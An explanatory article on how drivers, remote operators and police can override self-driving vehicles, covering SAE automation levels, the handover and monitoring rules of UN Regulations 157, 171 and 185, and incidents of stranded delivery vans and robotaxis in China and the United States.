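# Human Override of Self-Driving Vehicles: Design, Safety Evidence and Tampering

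## Who can take control of a self-driving vehicle

A human override is an action by a person that replaces or stops what a self-driving vehicle's automated system is doing. The person may be a driver behind the wheel, a remote operator watching a screen or a police officer standing in the road. What each of them can make the vehicle do depends on its design and the law, and differs greatly between a private car with a driver and a delivery van with no seats.

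On 24 November 2026, a self-driving van delivering vegetables for the company Caiyiluo stopped at a junction in Xi'an, in north-west China. According to 后浪视频's short video report *无人配送车停路口不走，多辆公交车被堵* (2026), the light was green and nothing stood in the way, yet the van did not move for several minutes and several buses queued up behind it. Caiyiluo said the cameras are rather sensitive and had probably registered an obstacle that did not exist. Staff at a monitoring console had to intervene remotely before the van could drive on.

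The bus drivers could do little but wait. Vans of this sort have no cab, as the Henan newspaper 大河报 noted in *交警吐槽“它听不懂人话，根本不听指挥”* (2026), so a bystander has no steering wheel or pedals to use. The manager of a postal depot in Luoyang told the newspaper that staff set their van's timetable and route on a computer or phone and can watch it as it drives. Even so, the van has twice frozen after braking hard, and somebody had to go out to it.

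Other stuck vans have needed different remedies. *多辆自动物流车“趴窝”堵路？* (翁, 2026) gives the operator's account of a jam in Shenzhen on 6 August, when a bus broke down on a one-way street. Human drivers behind it reversed out or went round, but the delivery vans waited until the operator's support staff got them past the bus. According to commenters on a video described in *无人快递车与货车僵持20分钟不避让 最终被叉车硬核移走* (快科技, 2026), a courier van and an oncoming lorry faced each other on a country road for twenty minutes. Someone eventually lifted the van out of the way with a forklift, without overriding its driving system.

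### The driving task and the SAE levels

Engineers and regulators use the term "dynamic driving task" for what a driver does from moment to moment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines its two layers. Operational functions are the small, continuous corrections of steering, braking and acceleration that keep the vehicle in its lane and at a safe distance from others, and the immediate reactions that avoid a crash. Tactical functions are perceiving the surroundings and deciding on manoeuvres, such as whether and when to overtake, how fast to go and when to signal.

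Choosing the destination and the route is not part of the driving task, so a person at a desk can send a van to the wrong place without driving it or holding an override. On 31 August 2026, a van made by Zelos, a Chinese start-up, drove the wrong way along a street in Xi'an as schools were closing, and blocked a bus. *西安一无人配送车高峰期逆行挡停公交车* (马, 2026) reports that, according to Zelos's customer service, the company had shut the van down for debugging and the route settings were probably to blame.

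*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), standard J3016 of the engineering society SAE, sorts driving automation into six levels by how much of the driving task the system performs. For override, the difference that matters between levels is who must act when the system fails.

| Level | SAE name | Who must act when the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The driver, who is doing all the driving anyway |
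| 1 | Driver Assistance | The driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The driver, who must be watching the road |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | A fallback user, who may look away but must respond when asked |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The vehicle itself, within set conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The vehicle itself, wherever a person could drive |

From Level 3 upwards the usual name for the system is an automated driving system, or ADS.

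Level 2 systems rely on the driver to watch the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules for these systems, defines driver override as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. The system may never limit the driver's ability to intervene, and the driver always remains responsible.

However, drivers may not keep watching. UNECE concedes in its introduction that the better the system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. It also concedes that driver monitoring (sensors that check for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road) cannot directly detect whether a driver's mind is wandering. If the driver ignores the warnings, even a Level 2 system has to bring the car to a halt.

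At Level 3 the ADS does all the driving while it is on, and the person in the seat becomes a fallback user. *Levels of Automation*, from the American carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a feature for slow, dense motorway traffic. When the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins, the system alerts the person to resume driving. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's copy of the SAE table, lists the duties of the fallback user, who may look away from the road. They must be receptive to a request to resume driving and respond in good time. They must also respond to some vehicle failures without waiting for a request, and decide whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue safely.

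At Level 4, the vehicle does that last job itself, so it can travel with no one inside. That is why robotaxis and driverless delivery vans aim for this level.

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is slightly less clear than it appears in the table. When SAE revised the standard in 2021, the trade magazine Assembly reported that a Level 3 system might perform some of the fallback itself and that a Level 4 system might still alert the people inside. The levels differ in who is required to act, and a passenger in a Level 4 car has no duty to respond to an alert.

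### Stopping, advising and driving

People use "taking control" of a self-driving vehicle loosely to mean stopping it, advising it or driving it. Someone who can stop the vehicle may have no say in what happens next. Someone who can advise it can supply information or answer a question, for instance by confirming that the road ahead is clear, while the ADS goes on driving. Only someone with the power to drive it can steer, brake and accelerate.

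European law allows a "remote intervention operator" to assist a fully automated vehicle but not to drive it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for these vehicles. The French transport ministry's DGITM (2024) quotes the regulation's definition of this operator as a person outside the vehicle who may carry out the tasks of an on-board operator remotely when that is safe. FAME's *Remote intervention operator* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, adds that the ADS must continue to perform the driving task throughout.

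SAE's 2021 revision likewise defined remote assistance and remote driving separately. News reports seldom make this distinction. Caiyiluo's explanation does not make clear whether its staff in Xi'an told the van that its obstacle was not real or steered it across the junction themselves.

The people who might hold these powers are not equally equipped to use them. The driver of a conventional car can stop it and drive it, and has no need to advise it. A test safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel while a company tests its system, has the same controls. Waymo's specialists did this in Denver before the company prepared to run its cars there without them.

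A passenger in a driverless car has much less control. An older version of the SAE text, which a user reposted on Alibaba Cloud's developer site, allows the vehicle's user to request a minimal risk condition. It also allows the system to delay a requested disengagement, and the system generally disengages only after the vehicle has reached that condition or a driver has begun to drive. The delay makes sense because a system that switched off immediately at speed would leave the car with no driver. A passenger can therefore only request an override, and the vehicle may not carry it out immediately.

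A remote operator can usually advise. Whether the same person can also stop the vehicle or drive it varies from one operator to another.

Police officers and firefighters often have the most urgent need to control a self-driving vehicle but the least power to do so. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was slowing traffic on a freeway near San Francisco so officers could clear debris when a driverless Waymo tried to get past the patrol cars. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers held it back by blocking its path with their vehicles. Waymo has teams for remote assistance and emergency response, but the Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with the company about the incident.

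A traffic police chief in eastern Henan told 大河报 about a similar incident. Officers were holding back traffic to let schoolchildren cross, but a courier van with a green light kept pushing forward despite their signals. After a long stand-off, they moved the people aside and let the van go first. In July 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

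The European Commission's 2026 amendment sets approval tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. One test has to show that somebody outside the moving car can override or deactivate the system. Another tests what happens when a person inside uses the car's controls. In that case the car continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer", which need not give the person control. Once the car has reached a minimal risk condition, a human may drive it out of that condition in manual mode.

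### The minimal risk condition

According to the SAE text on Alibaba Cloud's site, a self-driving system that does not rely on a human to take over will bring the vehicle to a stop, called a minimal risk condition, if a failure affects its driving, if the user does not answer a request to intervene, or if the user asks it to stop.

By that standard, the Xi'an van was probably not in a minimal risk condition. According to Caiyiluo, the van's system had detected something in the road and was waiting for it to clear, which is ordinary driving. The Luoyang postal van follows a similar rule. It plays a spoken warning when an obstacle is about 2 metres away, stops at about 1.5 metres, and stays there until the obstacle has gone. If the obstacle is imaginary, it will never move away, so the wait has no natural end.

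A bus driver behind a stopped van can't see whether it is waiting or has ended its trip after a failure, but the difference determines what help it needs. If the van is waiting, someone needs to confirm that the road is clear, while after a failure it may need a repair or a human driver.

"Minimal" here is relative to carrying on with a system that can no longer cope, so the vehicle may still stop in a bad place. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck in them for up to two hours, as Fortune (2026) reported. During a San Francisco power cut in 2025, driverless cars stopped in the middle of junctions and obstructed other road users.

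A stopped vehicle's safety also depends on the attention of the drivers behind it. CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* describes an empty Waymo that stopped in a traffic lane with no sign, signal or marked crossing nearby. The driver directly behind stopped his van in time, but the next driver hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Both men had minor injuries.

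Waymo says the car was giving way to a pedestrian on the kerb, while the van driver says he saw nobody crossing. Police cited the driver who failed to stop, so the case is poor evidence that the Waymo did anything wrong. It does show that stopping in a live lane can be dangerous, whatever the reason.

An amendment to the UN's new regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs tracks, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording seems more accurate, because a car that has stopped on a flyover, for example, can still be at risk.

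The UN vehicle forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected entry into force to take about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives governments until the end of January 2027 to object.

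### Delivery vehicles

Automated delivery vehicles range from pavement robots, which two people could carry, to articulated lorries. Asianet Newsable's *Future Is Here?* describes a group of suitcase-sized, six-wheeled pavement robots in St Petersburg holding up traffic as they moved slowly over a pedestrian crossing. Starship Technologies, an established operator, uses a robot that weighs about 35 kg empty and travels at up to 6 km/h. A pavement robot has no cab, but anyone can usually push it aside.

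On 31 August 2026, at least twelve robots belonging to the American company Coco jammed a pavement in Chicago, according to 世界新聞網's *它們要去哪？* (2026). Coco said the robots had all replanned their routes at the same moment while leaving their base, and that its staff cleared them within minutes.

Small road vans are the next size up, and they make up most of the stranded vehicles in the Chinese reports. The Wire China describes them as electric, with two to ten cubic metres of space and a payload of up to a ton, so a full one can weigh well over a tonne. Chinese cities set their own speed limits for these vans, from 15 to 45 km/h, and some cities confine them to the cycle lane. Nikkei Asia's *China races ahead in robovans even as autonomous delivery challenges remain* describes vans with ten cubic metres of space that carry parcels along a fixed route at a Shenzhen railway station. They play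 a spoken warning to keep two metres away, and stop when somebody walks in front of them.

Neolix, a Beijing company, has put more than 16,000 vans on the road in 15 countries, according to S&P Global's *Neolix surpasses 100 million kilometers milestone with autonomous fleet worldwide*. The vans have no cab, so a person can override one only through a data link or by going to it.

The new UN regulation will cover road vans and lorries but apparently not pavement robots. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the regulation's scope as ranging from passenger and goods vehicles to light four-wheelers, and a six-wheeled pavement robot fits none of those categories.

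A loaded American articulated lorry can weigh 36 tonnes and travels at around 100 km/h. It then has roughly a hundred times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne van at 40 km/h, so it needs far more room to stop and does far more harm if it fails to stop safely. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in 2025. Its trucks are conventional tractor units with the automated system added, so they still have a cab, a steering wheel and pedals that a person could use. But the Swedish company Einride has built electric trucks with no cab.

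## How a driver in the seat overrides the system

A driver usually overrides an automated system by turning the steering wheel or pressing a pedal. The car's software then has to detect the action, determine whether the driver meant it, and return control. This is fairly simple at Level 2, because the driver should already be watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may have been reading a moment earlier, so the software also has to determine whether they are ready to drive.

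### From the steering wheel to the road

Most modern cars have an electric motor that helps turn the front wheels, and the automated system steers by sending commands to that motor. When the driver pulls on the steering wheel, a thin metal bar in the steering column twists slightly. A sensor measures the twist, and the control unit uses this measurement to determine how hard and in which direction the driver is pulling. Many cars also have a sensor in the steering wheel rim that detects hands, and other sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the pedals.

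The control unit compares each reading with a threshold and ignores any input below it as accidental. When a reading exceeds the threshold, the unit decides whether the car follows the driver's command or the system's, a step engineers call arbitration. For steering, the driver's command usually replaces the system's. For braking, the car can follow whichever command is stronger, so the driver can always add to the system's braking but can't cancel it with the brake pedal.

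Once the driver overrides the system, the motor stops applying the system's steering commands, either immediately or over about a second. A light, message or sound then confirms that the driver has taken over. Without that confirmation, the driver might let go of the wheel, believing the system is still steering.

In a car whose steering column mechanically links the steering wheel to the road wheels, a driver who pulls hard enough can usually turn the car even if the software fails to respond. Some newer cars have steer-by-wire, which replaces that link with an electrical signal, so the override depends on the sensors, the software and the motor all working.

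### Where to set the threshold

If the steering threshold is too low, a knock from a knee can switch the system off, and the driver may not notice that nobody is steering. If it is too high, the driver has to pull hard against the motor, possibly while trying to avoid something. When the motor then gives way, the sudden loss of resistance can send the car further across the road than the driver intended.

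Force alone doesn't reliably show whether a driver meant to take over, since an accidental knock can be harder than a deliberate pull. A knock is usually shorter, though, so designers can also require the pull to last for a minimum time. At 130 km/h a car covers 3.6 metres every tenth of a second, so with a 0.3-second minimum, for example, it would travel about 11 metres farther before the system disengages.

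The driver's gaze is another clue. A tug on the wheel is more likely to be deliberate if the driver is watching the road than if they are reaching into the back seat. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It uses all three clues by requiring a steering threshold that includes a force and a duration and varies with whether the driver is attentive. Presumably an attentive driver can override the system with a lighter pull, although the text does not state this.

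It also gives no figures. The manufacturer chooses the thresholds and justifies them to the technical service, the body that tests the vehicle for approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016) records that OICA, the carmakers' international association, wanted objective thresholds in the rules for assisted steering, where the draft only required cars to suppress "excessive" intervention. Fixed figures would have made the effort needed to override similar across cars. Leaving them open allows the threshold to adapt to the driver, but two approved cars may then need quite different pulls on the wheel, which is awkward for someone driving an unfamiliar hire car.

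### Steering, braking and accelerating under Regulation 157

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time". The later clauses are more complicated, partly because they distinguish overriding from deactivating. A driver who overrides the system has priority over its steering or speed while it stays on, whereas deactivating the system switches it off.

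| What the driver does | What the system does | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Steers past the threshold while holding the wheel | Yields the steering and switches off | 6.3.1, 6.2.5.1 |
| Brakes harder than the system while holding the wheel | Yields the braking and switches off | 6.3.2, 6.2.5.1 |
| Brakes harder than the system with hands off the wheel | Yields the braking, keeps steering and issues a takeover request | 6.3.2, 6.3.4 |
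| Presses the accelerator while holding the wheel | May yield control of speed, and switches off if it does | 6.3.3, 6.2.5.1 |
| Presses the accelerator with hands off the wheel | May yield control of speed, keeps steering and issues a takeover request | 6.3.3, 6.3.4 |
| Switches on an indicator | Issues a takeover request | 6.3.5 |
| Uses the off switch | Switches off, provided the driver has control of the steering | 6.2.4 |

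The pedals also have thresholds, so brushing one with a foot does not trigger a takeover request. The off switch needs similar protection, such as requiring a long or double press.

Holding the wheel matters so much because a driver who brakes hard without holding it has taken over only part of the driving. If the system switched off at that point, nobody would be steering. So it keeps the car in its lane, lets the driver brake and alerts them to take over the rest.

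A driver has less power to override the system with the accelerator than with the brake. Clause 6.3.3 allows, but does not require, the accelerator to override the system, and the override must not make the system breach its other requirements. At 60 km/h, for example, the system must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the car in front. A driver who wants to follow more closely therefore has to take over the driving.

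Clause 6.3.6 most clearly contradicts "at any time". It allows the system to reduce or suppress the effect of any driver input that it detects is about to cause a collision. For example, if a driver wakes suddenly and swerves towards an unseen lorry in the next lane, the system may resist the steering because the car's sensors have detected the lorry.

Clause 6.2.5.3 also lets the system delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. The regulation counts a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s², about half of what good tyres manage on a dry road, could not prevent the crash. Manufacturers may use other override strategies for severe failures, but they must declare them and the technical service must assess them.

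The case for letting a system resist its driver depends on how reliable its sensors are. Caiyiluo's van in Xi'an had probably stopped for an obstacle that did not exist, and a car that falsely detected a lorry in the next lane could weaken a swerve that its driver needed. Clause 6.3.6 limits this risk by applying only when a collision is imminent and the driver's own input would cause it. Some risk remains because the software can't distinguish a false detection from a true one.

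Regulation 171 is simpler because it never allows a Level 2 system to limit the driver's ability to intervene. UNECE defines an override at this level as temporary, and the system can stay on without steering or braking. A driver can steer around a pothole, and the assistance may resume afterwards. Under Regulation 157, the same steering input ends automated driving if it exceeds the threshold, and automated driving stays off until the driver deliberately switches it back on.

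### A takeover request, second by second

A takeover request, which the UN rules call a transition demand, prompts the driver to resume driving. The system may issue one for a reason known in advance, such as a motorway exit, or for one that comes up on the way, such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching ambulance or a system fault. The driver can also trigger a request by unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second.

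The request begins with a visual signal and a sound or a vibration. If the driver was watching a film on the car's screen, the film stops. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not stop unless traffic requires it.

The driver can take over by steering, or by using a pedal while holding the wheel. During a takeover request, they can also take hold of the wheel without doing either, but the system then switches off only after confirming that they are attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head movements are directed towards driving.

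If the driver does not respond, the car begins an automatic stop no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The regulation's term for this is a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The table shows how far the car has travelled by each stage if it holds its speed until the automatic stop begins.

| Time since the request | Stage | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
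|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s at the latest | Stronger warning | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Automatic stop begins | 167 m | 361 m |
| About 14 s at 60 km/h, 19 s at 130 km/h | Standstill, after braking at 4 m/s² | 201 m | 524 m |

The distances in the first two rows are speed multiplied by time, where 60 km/h is 16.7 metres per second and 130 km/h is 36.1. Braking adds a distance equal to the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 35 metres from 60 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h. Gentler braking would increase that distance.

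For a planned event, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. A car travelling at a constant 130 km/h would have to issue it at least 524 metres before its motorway exit. Roadworks are harder because the system can only issue the request once it detects them. If it first detects them 300 metres ahead, a car that held 130 km/h for the full ten seconds would drive into them before the automatic stop began. The system therefore has to slow the car while the request is still active. Another clause requires the system to be able to stop the car before a blockage in its lane from any speed at which the system operates.

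Simulated takeovers in research can be less forgiving. In the study *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), the takeover request, an icon of hands on a wheel, appeared seven seconds before the system's limit. The automation switched off when the participant pressed a button or the car reached the limit, and the participant then had to steer out of the hazard. A car approved under Regulation 157 could not simply switch off its automation when time ran out. This difference matters when comparing takeover times from experiments with the ten seconds in the rules.

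Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an automatic stop, so that they can reach a hard shoulder if there is one and traffic allows. Systems limited to lower speeds may stop in their lane. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. Once it has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car won't move again without manual input, and the driver can't use the system again until they restart the car.

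### Why steering and brakes need a backup

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. If the power steering fails, they notice immediately and turn the wheel harder. At Level 3, the driver may need several seconds to take the wheel, which is far too long for them to serve as that backup.

If a car's steering motor fails at 130 km/h on a gentle motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre, and the wheels straighten, the car will drift about 0.9 metres sideways in 1.2 seconds, after travelling 42 metres. That is roughly the space between the car's side and the lane marking, so the car would be leaving its lane before the stronger warning started.

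Manufacturers add redundancy, meaning a second way to steer and brake that works when the first has failed. For example, a car might have a steering motor with two sets of windings, each with its own electronics, and two separate means of applying the brakes. If each of two circuits had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in that hour would be one in a trillion.

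Making backup systems independent is difficult. Two steering circuits that share a battery, for example, will both fail when it does. GlobalAutoRegs summarises amendments to a UN braking regulation that require independent energy reserves and warning devices. The amendments also set requirements for a secondary braking system whose force the driver or the ADS can adjust, since a backup that could only brake fully would be dangerous in traffic.

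Regulation 157 also allows for severe vehicle failures that redundancy does not cover, such as loss of the power supply, brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. In these cases the automatic stop may begin immediately, without the ten-second wait, and the car may brake harder than 4 m/s². The system must still aim to make a safe handover possible, although it may be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements.

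### How the car monitors its driver

Driver monitoring usually relies on a small infrared camera near the steering wheel or the instruments. Software locates the driver's face in each image and estimates where the head is pointing, where the eyes are looking and whether the eyelids are closed. Sensors in the seat, the belt buckle and the steering wheel provide the rest of the data.

Under Regulation 157, the system uses this information to check two things. While it is driving, it checks that the driver is available, meaning in the seat, belted and able to respond to a request. When the driver takes back the wheel, it checks that they are attentive. A driver reading a newspaper can pass the first check but not the second.

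The driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two separate signs of activity in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control that only the driver can reach. Otherwise, the car gives a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over.

Under these allowances, a driver who fell asleep just after passing the checks could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warnings and at least ten seconds of takeover request. The automatic stop would begin 55 seconds after they dozed off, and at 130 km/h the car would have travelled almost two kilometres. Because the system is driving the whole time, the nap is dangerous only if the car meets something the system can't handle over that distance. Manufacturers may design the system to act sooner, since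 the regulation allows it to judge the driver unavailable at any time.

Monitoring serves a different purpose at Level 2, because the driver must supervise continuously. Older systems mostly check for hands on the wheel, which shows that the driver could steer but not that they are watching the road. Newer ones check the driver's eyes and allow hands-free driving, which raises the worry that drivers will stop paying attention when their hands are idle.

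*FAT Schriftenreihe 369*, a report in a German car industry research series, compared hands-on systems with hands-free systems that monitor the driver's gaze. Drivers using the hands-free systems watched the road at least as much, and being allowed to drive hands-free did not make them slower to intervene when the system reached its limits. This suggests that gaze monitoring can compensate for drivers taking their hands off the wheel, though some of the designs were prototypes.

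### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a driver's mistaken belief about what the car is doing. The dangerous kind is thinking that the system is driving when it is only assisting or is off.

In a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 systems, the two feel much the same from the driver's seat because both hold the lane and keep a distance from the car ahead. If the Level 3 system handed over to the Level 2 system when the driver touched the wheel, the driver might feel the car still steering and go back to reading. Regulation 157 forbids the car from automatically entering any other mode that provides continuous steering or speed control when the Level 3 system switches off. Emergency braking and stability control stay on because they act only in emergencies and drivers would not mistake them for a system that is driving the car.

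The regulation also requires the car to show a symbol of a steering wheel or a vehicle while the system is active. The symbol must be marked "A" or "AUTO" unless it is one of the UN's standard symbols. The car must also have an indication that the driver can notice from the corner of an eye, such as a light along the rim of the steering wheel. This indication must change when a takeover request starts, for example by flashing or changing colour.

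Level 2 systems have more states for drivers to confuse. Besides off and active, Regulation 171 defines two stand-by modes: passive, in which the system does not steer or brake but could start at any moment, and inactive, in which something prevents it from starting. Drivers are unlikely to learn these terms, but they need to know whether the car will steer round the next bend.

Different makers also use different symbols, sounds and ways of overriding. UNECE's introduction to Regulation 171 suggests a common standard for all three, so that drivers could switch safely between makes. It adds that no rule can guarantee that drivers read or understand the instructions.

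### Immediate or gradual handover

Under Regulation 157, the handover of steering works mostly like a switch, so there is never any doubt about who is steering. On a bend, however, the motor is holding the wheel at an angle. If it releases the wheel all at once, the driver has to supply the whole force, and the car may lurch if they are not ready.

The alternative is shared control, in which the car follows a mixture of two commands. A simple version is:

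steering command = (1 − w) × system's command + w × driver's command

The weight w is 0 when the system is driving and 1 when the driver is. An immediate handover moves w from 0 to 1 in one step. A gradual handover might take two or three seconds, so the driver feels the load build up and has time to correct a poor first movement.

However, a mixture can be wrong in an emergency. If the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid a fallen ladder while the system holds straight on, a weight of 0.5 gives 5 degrees, and the car may hit the ladder. A sensible design would raise the driver's weight quickly when an attentive driver makes a firm movement and slowly when the driver is just settling in. This design has the same problem as the steering threshold, because it has to infer the driver's intent from a pull on the wheel.

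Regulation 157 allows a limited form of gradual handover. After the system switches off, a corrective steering function may continue to help and then fade out, so that the driver gets used to steering again.

### Regulation 185

In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185 on automated driving systems, which covers many more kinds of vehicle and road than Regulation 157. According to the United Nations notice, more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying treaty would have to object to block it. The forum also adopted Global Technical Regulation 26, a companion document for countries such as the United States that don't use the UN's approval system.

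*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the automotive security company Autocrypt, describes the technical requirements of the two as the same. Both divide automated features into those that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) and those that don't (ADSF-2). An ADSF-1 must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If no fallback user is available, or the user does not respond, the vehicle has to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the new name for a minimal risk condition.

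The new rules rely much less on numbers. The draft of the companion regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It did require the system to give immediate feedback on whether an attempt to activate a feature had succeeded, which should reduce mode confusion. Japan's representative at the UN forum explained in March 2026 that approval depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe and its monitoring of vehicles in use than on tests with a pass mark, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach suits a regulation that has to cover everything from a motorway car to a driverless van, but it leaves more to each approval authority's judgement.

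A fallback user must be "suitably engaged" before the system gives up control, which includes looking at the area relevant to driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April proposal to define that area in the official guidance as the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at just one of these might be enough, depending on the situation. Including the instruments seems lenient, because a driver can look at the speedometer without knowing what is on the road.

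In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of amendments to tighten Regulation 185, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Some would add provisions that Regulation 157 already has, such as warnings that grow stronger when the user does not respond, and the automatic suspension of films and games that the vehicle provides. This suggests that Regulation 185 is looser than its predecessor on these points.

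Other amendments concern when a handover begins and how it can fail. The adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover starts, so the group wants to specify that an early "get ready" notice does not start one. If the user is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the system would have to cancel the handover and bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had requested the handover, the system could keep driving instead. In both cases, it would have to tell the user promptly that the handover had ended and why.

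The same group proposes a gradual handover. The system would keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover was complete, reducing its own steering and braking as the user took over. It could increase them again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. This goes further than Regulation 157, which lets the system resist a driver only when the driver's input is about to cause a crash.

The group also wants to settle whether a user can insist on driving. It argues that readers could take the current text to require the system to begin handing over control whenever the user asks. Under its proposed amendment, an ADSF-2 would begin the handover only if it determined that the user was available to drive. If a drunk passenger climbed into the driver's seat of a car that can drive itself home and asked to drive, the system would respond to the request but might not hand over control.

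Some vehicles may go further and disable the manual controls altogether while the ADS is active. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft in May, gives this as an example of a safeguard against misuse. It could prevent a robotaxi passenger from taking the wheel, but it would be hard to reconcile with a quick override in a car with a fallback user. The forum amended the fallback requirements again before the June vote, so summaries of earlier drafts may be out of date on the details.

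The working group for the regulation's second phase will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its draft amendments are due by January 2029, so the first vehicles approved under Regulation 185 may well be on the road before governments settle these questions.

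## How people outside the vehicle intervene

People outside a self-driving vehicle can intervene remotely or at the roadside. Remote assistance and remote driving both use a data link. At the roadside, a police officer or firefighter can sometimes get in and drive, but only if the vehicle has a driver's seat and controls.

### Remote assistance, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software detects the cones but can't tell which lane they close. The car may slow down or stop, and it sends a question to a remote assistant, whom Waymo calls a fleet response agent. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D image of what its sensors have detected. The agent can also rewind the video, for instance to check whether a stationary lorry has only just pulled up.

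The agent's simplest answer is to mark a lane as closed. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane, or can draw a path for it to consider. Waymo gives the example of a blocked, narrow street where a truck needs to get through. Its cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but the agent's guidance helps the car do so to make room.

The car keeps analysing its sensor data while it waits, so it may find a way forward before the agent replies. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help.

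An agent's answer may be out of date by the time it arrives. If the agent takes ten seconds to decide that the road is clear, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover 14 metres, roughly the width of a four-lane street. The car therefore has to check the answer against what its sensors detect now. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, if the two don't match, the ADS can request clarification, or reject the guidance and stay where it is safe. A stopped car may later set off again by itself, or Waymo may have to send a roadside crew to retrieve it.

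This check works much better for detecting that a proposed path runs into a wall than for judging whether a man waving his arms is directing traffic. When the car asks for help because its software can't interpret a scene, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In Austin, for example, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

Waymo calls this arrangement advice and says its ADS is in control at all times. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators. The dispute is partly about the word "driver", which could mean the person who moves the wheel or the person whose judgement determines where the car goes.

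Whether a remote worker counts as an assistant or a driver affects who may do the job. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, defines the two roles separately, as SAE does. In California, remote assistants must also be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there, so their powers go beyond advice.

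A remote driver needs a state permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record. A remote assistant needs only a valid licence and the manufacturer's training and certification. The licence can be foreign, as the DMV confirmed to legislators preparing the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The looser requirements for assistants make sense if the vehicle can catch their mistakes. But it often can't catch mistakes about what something means, and Koopman's view seems stronger in those cases.

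### Remote driving

A remote driver sits at a desk with screens and controls, such as a steering wheel and pedals or a joystick. The vehicle's cameras record the scene, an onboard computer compresses the video, and a mobile network carries it to the desk. The driver's steering and pedal movements travel back as commands, which the vehicle carries out. The vehicle moves only when the remote driver acts, whereas a remote assistant's answer just helps the ADS choose its next move.

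Companies differ in how much they rely on remote driving. Changing Lanes reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses a model similar to Waymo's, while the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving. Tesla allows it only in difficult situations, after its staff have tried the other ways of intervening, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Tesla says it limits remote driving to 10 mph (16 km/h).

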